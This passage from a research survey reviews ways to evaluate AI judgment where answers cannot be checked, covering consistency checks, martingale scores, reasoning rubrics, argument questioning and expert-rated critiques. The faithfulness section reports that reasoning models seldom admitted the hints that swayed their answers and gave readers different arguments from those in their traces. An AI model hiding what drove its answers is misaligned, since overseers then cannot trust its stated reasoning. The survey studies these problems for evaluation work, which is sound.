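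Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from contradictions that persist across wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging its answers across wordings would remove much of them. Gemini's tended to persist, so asking again would not help.

Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the two routes disagreed badly, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where they agreed. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if one route gives 60% and the other 40%, at least one must be wrong by ten points or more. Hard questions probably also cause both contradictions and errors, so the correlation may not mean that contradictions cause errors, but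 the gaps can still help identify which answers to distrust.

The gap doesn't show which answer to distrust. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested two systems that sort customers' requests into 150 types, comparing their direct answers with answers rebuilt by first choosing among ten broad categories. Going through the categories lowered one system's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised the other's by 21.3.

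### Questions that never resolve

Consistency checks are most needed on philosophical and strategic questions, where no outcome will ever show which answer was right. Cooper and colleagues built the ACCoRD benchmark for these questions as part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. Language models wrote close to 14,000 consistency rules of 18 types. After an automated check, the researchers reviewed and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. Some rules concern probabilities. For example, if two copies of a model answer separately, one should not give a claim a lower probability than the other gives to that claim and a second claim both being true. Other rules concern preferences, where a model might contradict itself by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

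A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and in August 2026 the best models still scored well below that. By contrast, leading models already exceeded 95% accuracy on older tests of logical consistency, according to *LogiConBench*, a benchmark presented in 2026. Avoiding plain contradictions between statements seems much easier than giving probabilities and preferences that fit together.

Cooper and colleagues argue that when a model answers a set of questions inconsistently, that is a good reason not to trust its reasoning about them by default. This seems right, but they can't calculate how closely ACCoRD scores follow accuracy, because these questions have no known answers. The evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from work on elections, stock prices and invented textile plants.

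### Repairing contradictions

If contradictions accompany errors, removing them might improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model a question and a related one, such as its negation, and then answers with the bettor's corrected probability. If the model gave an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance, the corrected probability of the event would be 44.9%.

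The researchers applied this to GPT-4o-mini for up to four rounds. The model became more consistent on the type of check used to correct it, especially when that was negation. But it did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. Even on the targeted check, some contradictions can remain. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of the same question, correcting each of the first two against the next wording produces about 55% and 65%, which still disagree.

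The two inconsistent election forecasts, a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, come from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). The obvious repair is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it worse. We can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone, but we might from the reasons behind them. For example, one forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on a general impression of the economy.

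Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts, together with the reasoning for each, and revise them. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with access to web search. They tested the method on 1,587 ForecastBench questions and compared it with simpler ones. In the table, the contradictions are between probabilities that should add up to 100%, and lower is better in both columns:

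| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the two methods that removed every contradiction, one brought a small gain and the other a loss. When Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from combining the evidence behind several forecasts, with contradictions useful mainly as a sign that the forecasts needed reconciling. The small model had also learned from real outcomes during training, which an evaluator of forecasts for 2040 would not have.

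### Revisions over time

A forecaster's answers should also fit together from one day to the next. If she expects to say 70% tomorrow, she has reason to say 70% today. News will change her forecast, but she should not expect it to rise or fall on average. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test based on this idea in 2021. It measures uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, on average over many questions:

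sum of squared revisions = fall in uncertainty

A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% again and back to 50% has squared revisions totaling 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, but is no more certain than when she started. Someone who often does this is probably reacting to news that means little. Another forecaster might climb from 50% to 90% in four steps of ten points. His squared revisions total only 0.04, while his uncertainty has fallen by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. If that is typical of him, anyone who has seen his first step can guess the next, and he should have moved faster. A single question is weak evidence in either case, because real news sometimes arrives in such patterns.

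He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same principle to a model's written reasoning. A second language model reads the reasoning and estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step supports the claim. The researchers then fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. A rational reasoner would have a score of zero. With a score of 0.1, a model's estimate will on average move six points further upward when it starts at 80% than when it starts at 20%, so the model's reasoning tends to strengthen its initial belief.

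He and colleagues tested six models with three sets of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on decisions about whether to accept research papers, and 0.103 on disputed opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView. The models' reasoning was therefore most likely to reinforce their first view on the questions without an answer key. Instructions to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

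On forecasting questions, models with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. The researchers found no such link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are so noisy. A positive score may also reflect writing style rather than stubbornness. A model that opens with a cautious sentence and commits to an answer only at the end will seem to grow more confident, even if its estimate never changed.

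### Repeating the same case

A weather forecaster who always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent and useless. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise in 2003 that takes account of this. They argued that an expert should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when a case comes up again:

index = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

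Suppose Eva rates three research plans twice, weeks apart. She gives the first plan 2 and then 3, the second 5 and 6, and the third 8 and 9. Her average ratings are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 9. The variance between her two ratings of the same plan is 0.5. Dividing 9 by 0.5 gives her an index of 18. Fred gives the same plans 4 and 7, 6 and 3, and 5 and 8. His averages have a variance of only 1 and his repeat ratings have a variance of 4.5, so his index is 0.22. Even without knowing which plan is best, we can see that Fred's ratings contain little information.

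Eva's may not contain any more. She could be judging plans mainly by their length, like the graders who reported how long essays were instead of how good they were.

Language models can also get a high index too easily. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs on 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so repeating each question word for word would make almost any differences between its answers to different questions look like expertise. An evaluator should change the wording or the order of the options, and count any resulting change in the answer as inconsistency. This is a harder test, as Baig and colleagues found when they swapped the order of research proposals.

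### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass many consistency checks by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that this passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. By the rules in the table, it also passes the consequence and conjunction checks. But it fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. In their experiment, that check tracked accuracy best, followed by one that extends it to three events. This may be because both are hard to pass without distinguishing between events. A forecaster who never changes a forecast also passes Augenblick and Rabin's test, because the revisions and the fall in uncertainty are both zero.

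More consistency checks will not expose a false but coherent picture of the world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. If she answers every question accordingly, no bettor can guarantee a profit against her, though one who bet against the rise would soon make a lot of money. More realistically, a model that was certain in 2024 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and everything computer scientists had derived from it would have been wrong, even though its answers were perfectly coherent.

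Evaluators can also end up rewarding rigid answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's belief holds up when combined with other claims the model doesn't reject. They estimated beliefs from the model's internal activity and calculated the share of those other claims that don't overturn the belief. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject tested, less stable beliefs changed more on average when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs the model held equally strongly.

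A model should keep its belief that Paris is in France whatever a user says. Its forecasts should not change because of irrelevant remarks, but they should change in response to news. A model that gives the same probability under every wording and challenge will do well on most of these tests, even if it also ignores the first results on election night.

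## Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion

Suppose two models both give a 40% chance of a nursing shortage in 2040. One supports its forecast with estimates of how many nurses will retire and how many students will qualify, and the other cites only pressure on health systems. Nobody can check the forecast yet, and a consistency check would treat the two answers alike, but the first model's reasoning is better. Process-based grading scores the reasoning, on the assumption that people and models that reason well will usually judge well too.

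### Standards for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have graded reasoning in this way since 2007, because their analysts often write about things nobody can check at the time, such as a foreign leader's intentions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law that sought to improve analysis and created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which set out standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the number of standards has grown from four to eight and then nine. The amended version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to train in the standards every year.

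The standards require a report to describe the quality of its sources, explain how uncertain its judgments are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. One of the nine standards requires accurate judgments, but a reviewer can apply most of the others on the day the analyst finishes the report.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

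Researchers tested the first assumption in an experiment published in 2019. Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a rubric (a written list of criteria) based on the directive. Individual ratings were unreliable, even though the raters had trained together and compared their scoring beforehand. Averages of several raters' scores were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters.

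### Accountable for reasoning or for results

Psychologists have tested the third assumption by telling some people they will have to justify how they reached a decision, and others that only the result will count. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe research that emphasises the benefits of judging people on process, and point out what it overlooks. Most of the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks where the experimenters knew both the right answers and the best way to reach them.

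A longer experiment took place in the last season of the IARPA forecasting tournament, in 2014 and 2015. The organisers trained 1,850 volunteers in good forecasting practice and randomly assigned them to three groups. They scored one group only on accuracy, another only on process, and the third on both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the volunteers' written explanations without seeing the volunteers' probabilities.

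The organisers then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored them on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the group judged on process 0.33. The gap grew over the ten months. The volunteers had not been told exactly which habits counted, so deliberate gaming is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Those judged on process may have put more effort into writing good explanations, and less into getting the number right, than the others did.

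The volunteers judged on process did share their knowledge more effectively, which helped people who read their explanations forecast better. The organisers tried only one way of scoring process, and another might have done less harm to accuracy.

### How a rubric produces a score

Experts write a rubric and give each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An LLM judge then reads the model's answer and marks each criterion as met or not, and a program adds up the points.

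Suppose two models forecast how many nurses a country will need in 2040:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a range instead of a single figure | +3 | no | yes |
| Estimates how many nurses will retire or leave | +3 | yes | yes |
| Allows for an ageing population | +2 | yes | no |
| Considers how technology could change the work | +1 | yes | no |
| Presents a guess as an established fact | −3 | yes | no |

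One way to score the answers is to give credit both for meeting the positive criteria and for avoiding the faults:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight, ignoring signs

A earns 6 of the 12 possible points and scores 50%. B earns 6 for its content and 3 for not presenting a guess as fact, and scores 75%. A blank page would score 25%, because it also avoids that fault. Another formula subtracts points for faults and divides by the highest possible total, which is 9 here. It gives A 33%, B 67% and the blank page zero.

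The weights are judgments too. If the experts swapped the weights for giving a range and considering technology, the first formula would give A 67% and B 58%. The number of nurses each model predicted doesn't affect its score.

### Rubrics for moral and medical advice

Grading the reasoning seems especially suitable for moral questions, where people may never agree on the conclusion. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and fewer than half asked the models to justify their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* argues that evaluators should pay more attention to the quality of the reasoning and less to whether the verdict matches the reference answer.

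*MoReBench* (2025) does this on a large scale, with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others it must choose its own action, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each set.

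The researchers checked whether the rubrics were biased toward one side. For 30 dilemmas, a group of experts wrote good, middling and poor reasoning, and the scores separated the three levels. A second group wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good reasoning had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55, so there was no sign of bias, but 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small one.

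Two experts who marked the same answers against the criteria agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers compared LLM judges with the experts using an F1 score, which is lowered both by criteria a judge wrongly credits and by those it wrongly denies. A perfect judge scores 100, and one that flips a coin scores at most about 50. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77, but marking the test answers with it cost $156. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 76 and cost $1.91.

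They mainly graded the thinking trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The table shows the percentage of criteria that 14 models satisfied, counting a fault as satisfied if the model avoided it:

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
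| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

All 14 models date from 2025, so these figures don't show how well current ones would do. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics, programming or Chatbot Arena. This could mean that moral reasoning is a separate skill, or it could reflect how much each model writes in its trace. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote only that it should give a balanced analysis, while a small Qwen model worked through possible solutions and their consequences. Claude may have saved its analysis for the answer. For models whose developers hide the full trace, the researchers had to grade a summary.

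HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades medical advice against rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and was developed with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their scores fell by a third when only their worst performance counted, and the worst answer may matter more than the average to a patient with an emergency.

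Physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, checked agreement on 52 of the original cases. Physicians agreed with each other at an F1 score of 73, and LLM judges agreed with the physicians at 67. On the Japanese cases, two physicians reached an F1 of 76 with each other, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Deciding whether an answer "explains the risks clearly" still requires judgment, even if the judge only has to say yes or no.

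### When someone changes the rubric

An LLM judge may agree with people under one rubric but not under another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how models answer a three-part question when their reference material covers only some of the parts. An LLM judge gave a verdict on each part, such as "correctly answered" or "unsupported claim", and Mohammadi checked samples by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts.

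In the first check, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts, with a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved answers that were correct but added something the material didn't support, so Mohammadi created a new verdict for such answers. In the next check, they agreed on only 18 of 30 parts, and kappa fell to 0.45. Mohammadi attributed five of the twelve disagreements to his own mistakes and three to the judge's, and considered the other four borderline.

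The new verdict was hard to apply because the additions were often subtle. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but when a model was asked whether it could use one, it simply answered no. After Mohammadi wrote clearer rules, kappa recovered to 0.52 with the same judge and 0.61 with a stronger one. The exact size of the fall in kappa is uncertain because he was the only human rater and each check used a different sample of 30 parts.

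The stronger judge also changed the result of the evaluation. The original judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had scored its own answers ten percentage points above those of a small Llama model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the two models' scores were indistinguishable.

Clearer wording may not solve the problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. An evaluator who looked only at agreement among the judges would conclude that the rubric had improved.

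### Questioning a model about its reasons

Experts write a rubric before they see the answer, so it may miss a weakness that only one answer has. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, instead questioned models about the arguments they had made. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. A judge model first identified the type of argument each model had used, from a list based on the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton.

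Each type comes with standard questions, which the judge adapted to the case. Suppose a model says that a doctor should lie to a dying patient because the truth would cause distress. This is an argument from consequences, so the judge might ask how likely the distress is and what would happen if the patient discovered the lie. After the model answered the questions, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, graded its defence on whether its claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion, so a model could do well whichever side it took.

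The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any point. About 18% of defences failed, so two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.65, which is respectable but less impressive than the raw figure.

Most models defended their conclusions well. GPT-5.4 failed in 1% of cases and six others in 3–13%, but Llama 3.3 failed in 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. Their defences were nearly always relevant, and when the judges failed one, it was usually because it gave the conclusion too little support. Defences that scored poorly on support used words such as "may" and "might" more often. They were about as long as the better ones, so length did not cause the low scores.

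Some of this hedging probably did not deserve a low score, since a model may be right to become less sure when asked a good question about a hard dilemma. The judges found that a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 2% of cases. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot separate justified concessions from evasive ones. It is better at identifying defences that contradict themselves or rest on false claims, which are bad whatever the right verdict is.

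### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

All these methods grade the reasoning a model writes, but something else may have produced its answer. A person who rejects a job candidate because of their accent may sincerely cite a gap in the candidate's experience. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. If a model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only 1–20% of cases, according to a summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 models with downloadable weights, in which faithfulness ranged from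 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

Researchers can also damage one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes another 2026 experiment, in which damaging a step stopped having any effect about 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. The answer was apparently fixed by then, so a grader who gave marks for the remaining steps would be grading text that didn't affect it.

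A model may also give readers different reasons from the ones in its trace. Henselmans and colleagues compared the traces and answers of eight models and found a different type of argument in 20–42% of cases, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the arguments in the traces and 16% of those in the answers, perhaps because they are easier to defend in a few sentences. One judge model classified all the arguments, so some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent classification. But an evaluator who read only the answers could easily overestimate how much these models rely on arguments from consequences.

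Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it fails tests of faithfulness. A model that needs several steps to solve a hard problem may have to write them down, whereas it can follow a hint without writing anything. A research director who wants an argument she can check may not care what produced it. Faithfulness matters more when she can't fully check the argument and treats its quality as a sign that the conclusion is right, or that the model will judge the next plan well.

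### Whether better explanations go with better forecasts

Forecasting tournaments can test this, because people explain their forecasts and the outcomes later show who was right. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) showed that the language of an explanation contains clues to its writer's skill. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts and explanations from the IARPA tournament. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 features, such as using statistics, considering other views or relying on gut feeling. The researchers combined these features into one score, weighted to predict accuracy.

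For 5,190 of the explanations, they also had ratings from other forecasters. The table shows each score's correlation with accuracy:

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by other forecasters | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Features scored by GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Luck keeps the figures for single forecasts low. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and then even a perfect forecaster looks wrong. Averaging over at least ten forecasts removes much of the luck, and people who write better explanations turn out to be better forecasters. The difference between 0.40 and 0.50 could be due to chance, because only 141 forecasters had enough rated explanations.

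The comparison was also a little unfair to the human raters, because only GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability along with the explanation. Two of the most heavily weighted features for single forecasts, extreme confidence and whether the explanation matched the probability, are much easier to judge when the rater can see the probability.

In a second set of 42,809 explanations, for questions that resolved in 2025, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's ratings did (0.19 against 0.16), but predicted forecasters' overall accuracy less well (0.33 against 0.46). Karvetski and colleagues kept the weights from the earlier tournament, so the features carried over to new questions and new people.

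Both methods were better at spotting bad forecasts than at picking out the best ones. In the IARPA data, most of the improvement in accuracy came between the worst-explained forecasts and the middling ones. A track record was also more informative than an explanation. Forecasters' accuracy in a given year correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy the year before, and at 0.55 with the features of their explanations. Explanations are therefore most useful for screening out weak judgments from people who have no record yet.

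This is the best evidence that good reasons go with good judgment, but it doesn't show that the same holds for AI systems or for questions whose answers can't be known. The forecasters were human. A language model can write a fluent, factual explanation for almost any probability, so the quality of its explanations may reveal less about its accuracy. The researchers also needed thousands of forecasts on questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each feature, and nobody can do that for moral arguments.

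### What the method rewards by mistake

A rubric rewards answers for covering the points it lists. In the example about nurses, a model could earn credit by naming retirement, ageing and technology in one sentence each, without working out what any of them implies. It would get no credit for noticing something important that the experts had missed, such as a plan to recruit nurses from abroad. *MoReBench* includes criteria for how well a model weighs one consideration against another, and models satisfied those criteria least often.

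Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. In several families of models that *MoReBench* tested, the smaller models scored higher, apparently because they wrote out more of their reasoning. *MoReBench* therefore added a second score, which is the first score per 1,000 characters of the model's average response length. A model that scores 60 with an average of 3,000 characters gets 20, and one that scores 30 with an average of 1,000 characters gets 30. In most families, the largest model ranked first on this second score. The ranking depended on whether the evaluator adjusted for length, and there is no obvious way to decide how large the adjustment should be.

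People reward length even without a checklist. In the IARPA tournament, raters' scores correlated at 0.62 with the square root of an explanation's word count, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of a single forecast. Ratings of this kind made up half of the process score in the accountability experiment, which may help explain why the volunteers who were judged on process made less accurate forecasts. The ratings weren't very reliable either, with an average kappa of 0.24 between raters.

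Raters also liked explanations that presented many facts. Forecasts with such explanations did tend to be better, but raters gave the facts far more weight than they deserved after controlling for other features. An analyst who knows the standards can write a paragraph on alternative explanations after making up her mind, and a reviewer may be unable to tell that she never seriously considered them. The risk is greater with a model trained on rubric scores.

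Good-looking reasons can support a bad conclusion. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, Abbasloo (2026) asked 21 models to solve school mathematics problems, argue for a different answer, and then reconcile the two. Every model became less accurate. GPT-5-chat fell from 96% to 56%, so it often gave up a correct answer after reading a counterargument written by another copy of the same model. The instruction to reconcile the answers may have encouraged compromise, even though the problems had definite solutions. On a moral or strategic question, a grader would have no solution to compare with the argument. Some researchers ask experts to rate one objection at a time instead of grading a whole case at once.

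The method can also penalise people who are right but cannot say why. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can point to a symptom. In the IARPA data, explanations that relied on gut feeling tended to accompany less accurate forecasts, so raters of political forecasts have some reason to mark them down. But political forecasters rarely face the same situation twice, while the nurse has seen thousands of patients and learned what happened to them. A hospital could discover her skill by recording her warnings and checking how often they came true. A grader who saw only her written reasons would give her the same low mark as someone guessing.

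## Rating arguments when the conclusion is disputed

Grading a whole case for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, requires weighing many arguments at once, and a grader who already accepts the theory may be more generous. Rating a single objection is a smaller task. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still largely agree on how good a given objection to it is, and they built a benchmark on that idea.

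### Objections in context

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob wants to reply. He could argue that consequences aren't all that matters, since most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley even to save five others. Or he could argue that the theory breaks down in an infinite universe, where the total good may be infinite whatever anyone does. The trolley objection challenges the theory's central claim but relies on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute but leaves most of the theory intact.

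Each objection's value also depends on what Alice has already said. If she limited her claim to finite cases, the point about infinity is nearly irrelevant. If she has explained why she accepts the uncomfortable verdict about the trolley, Bob has to do more than mention it. Alice could agree with both points and remain a utilitarian. Cooper and colleagues therefore have raters judge each objection against a particular text, so they can see what its author has already answered.

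They admit that their thesis is hard to justify in theory. But they point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet opposing sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mainly teach the arguments. Carlsmith made a similar observation about how philosophers judge each other's papers.

### The LMCA dataset

Each item in LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) pairs a position, which is a text that makes or defends a claim, with a critique that attacks it. The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short:

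| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds against those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
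| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a fall of one-third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the chance that X is true, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.17, so the critique should remove about a sixth of a reader's confidence in Z. To choose the overall rating, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

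Experts often divide the credit differently and still arrive at a similar total. One position praises approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique describes a voter who slightly prefers A to B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she does best to vote only for A, so she has to think about strategy after all. Four experts rated this critique:

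| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The models' ratings for strength range from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings are within 0.08 of each other. Cooper and colleagues score a model on the product and ignore how the model divides it.

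The rubric also tries to keep raters from rewarding a critique just because it supports their side. A critique is no stronger for reporting that most philosophers reject a view, and a bare statement of disagreement should get a low score. Raters also shouldn't give credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who wrote the position would obviously have known it. For example, if a position recommends a policy because of one advantage, a critique that says only that the policy could have disadvantages has no value, even though it is true.

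### A worthless critique that a model rated 0.9

Philosophers since David Hume have debated whether facts about how things are can ever imply how someone ought to act. One position in LMCA is that they can, based on the following argument. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises are supposed to be plain facts, one about what a person believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true.

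One argument tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to do something and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone with no moral views could accept it. Another critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques are clear and have the same conclusion, that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", so a rater who judged them by their conclusion would have scored them alike.

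Claude Opus 4 rated the worthless critique 0.9. It identified the premise as a description of a belief, but treated the "ought" inside the belief as enough to defeat the argument and called the critique insightful. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong answer without much reasoning. Methods such as showing the model examples first made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

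### From ratings to a score

Scoring a model by the average squared difference between its ratings and an expert's would reward it for avoiding extreme ratings. Suppose the expert rates every critique either 0 or 1, and a model can tell which is which 80% of the time. If the model also answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, its error falls to 0.16, although it makes the same mistakes. A model that is right only 60% of the time would have an error of 0.40 if it answered 0 or 1, and 0.25 if it rated everything 0.5. On the real data, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than someone would get by giving every critique the average overall rating, which was a little over 0.3.

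Forecasting tournaments reward moderate answers on purpose, because a probability is supposed to show how unsure the forecaster is. A rating is supposed to show how good the critique is, and Cooper and colleagues mostly want to know whether a model can tell the better critique from the worse. Their ranking loss therefore compares pairs of critiques of the same position. A model loses nothing if it puts a pair in the expert's order. If it reverses the order, it loses the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if it rates the critiques equally, it loses half the gap. Then:

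ranking loss for a position = total lost on all pairs / number of pairs

Suppose the expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model rates them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The model orders the 0.9 and 0.4 critiques correctly. It wrongly puts the 0.3 critique above both of the others, for penalties of 0.6 and 0.1, so its loss is 0.7 / 3, or 0.23. Misordering two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 would add a penalty of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert could easily have rated them the other way round. The final score is the average loss over all positions.

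GPT-5 did best in the 2025 paper, with a loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Turning on extended reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered Claude Opus 4's loss from 0.099 to 0.094 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Newer models may benefit more from reasoning. In a small test from the same team's *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it gave only a number.

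The ranking loss can't use positions that have only one critique, and it doesn't show whether a model's 0.9 means the same as an expert's. A second measure adds up the gaps between the model's ratings and the expert's, ignoring signs:

weighted loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead weight gap + 0.05 × single issue gap

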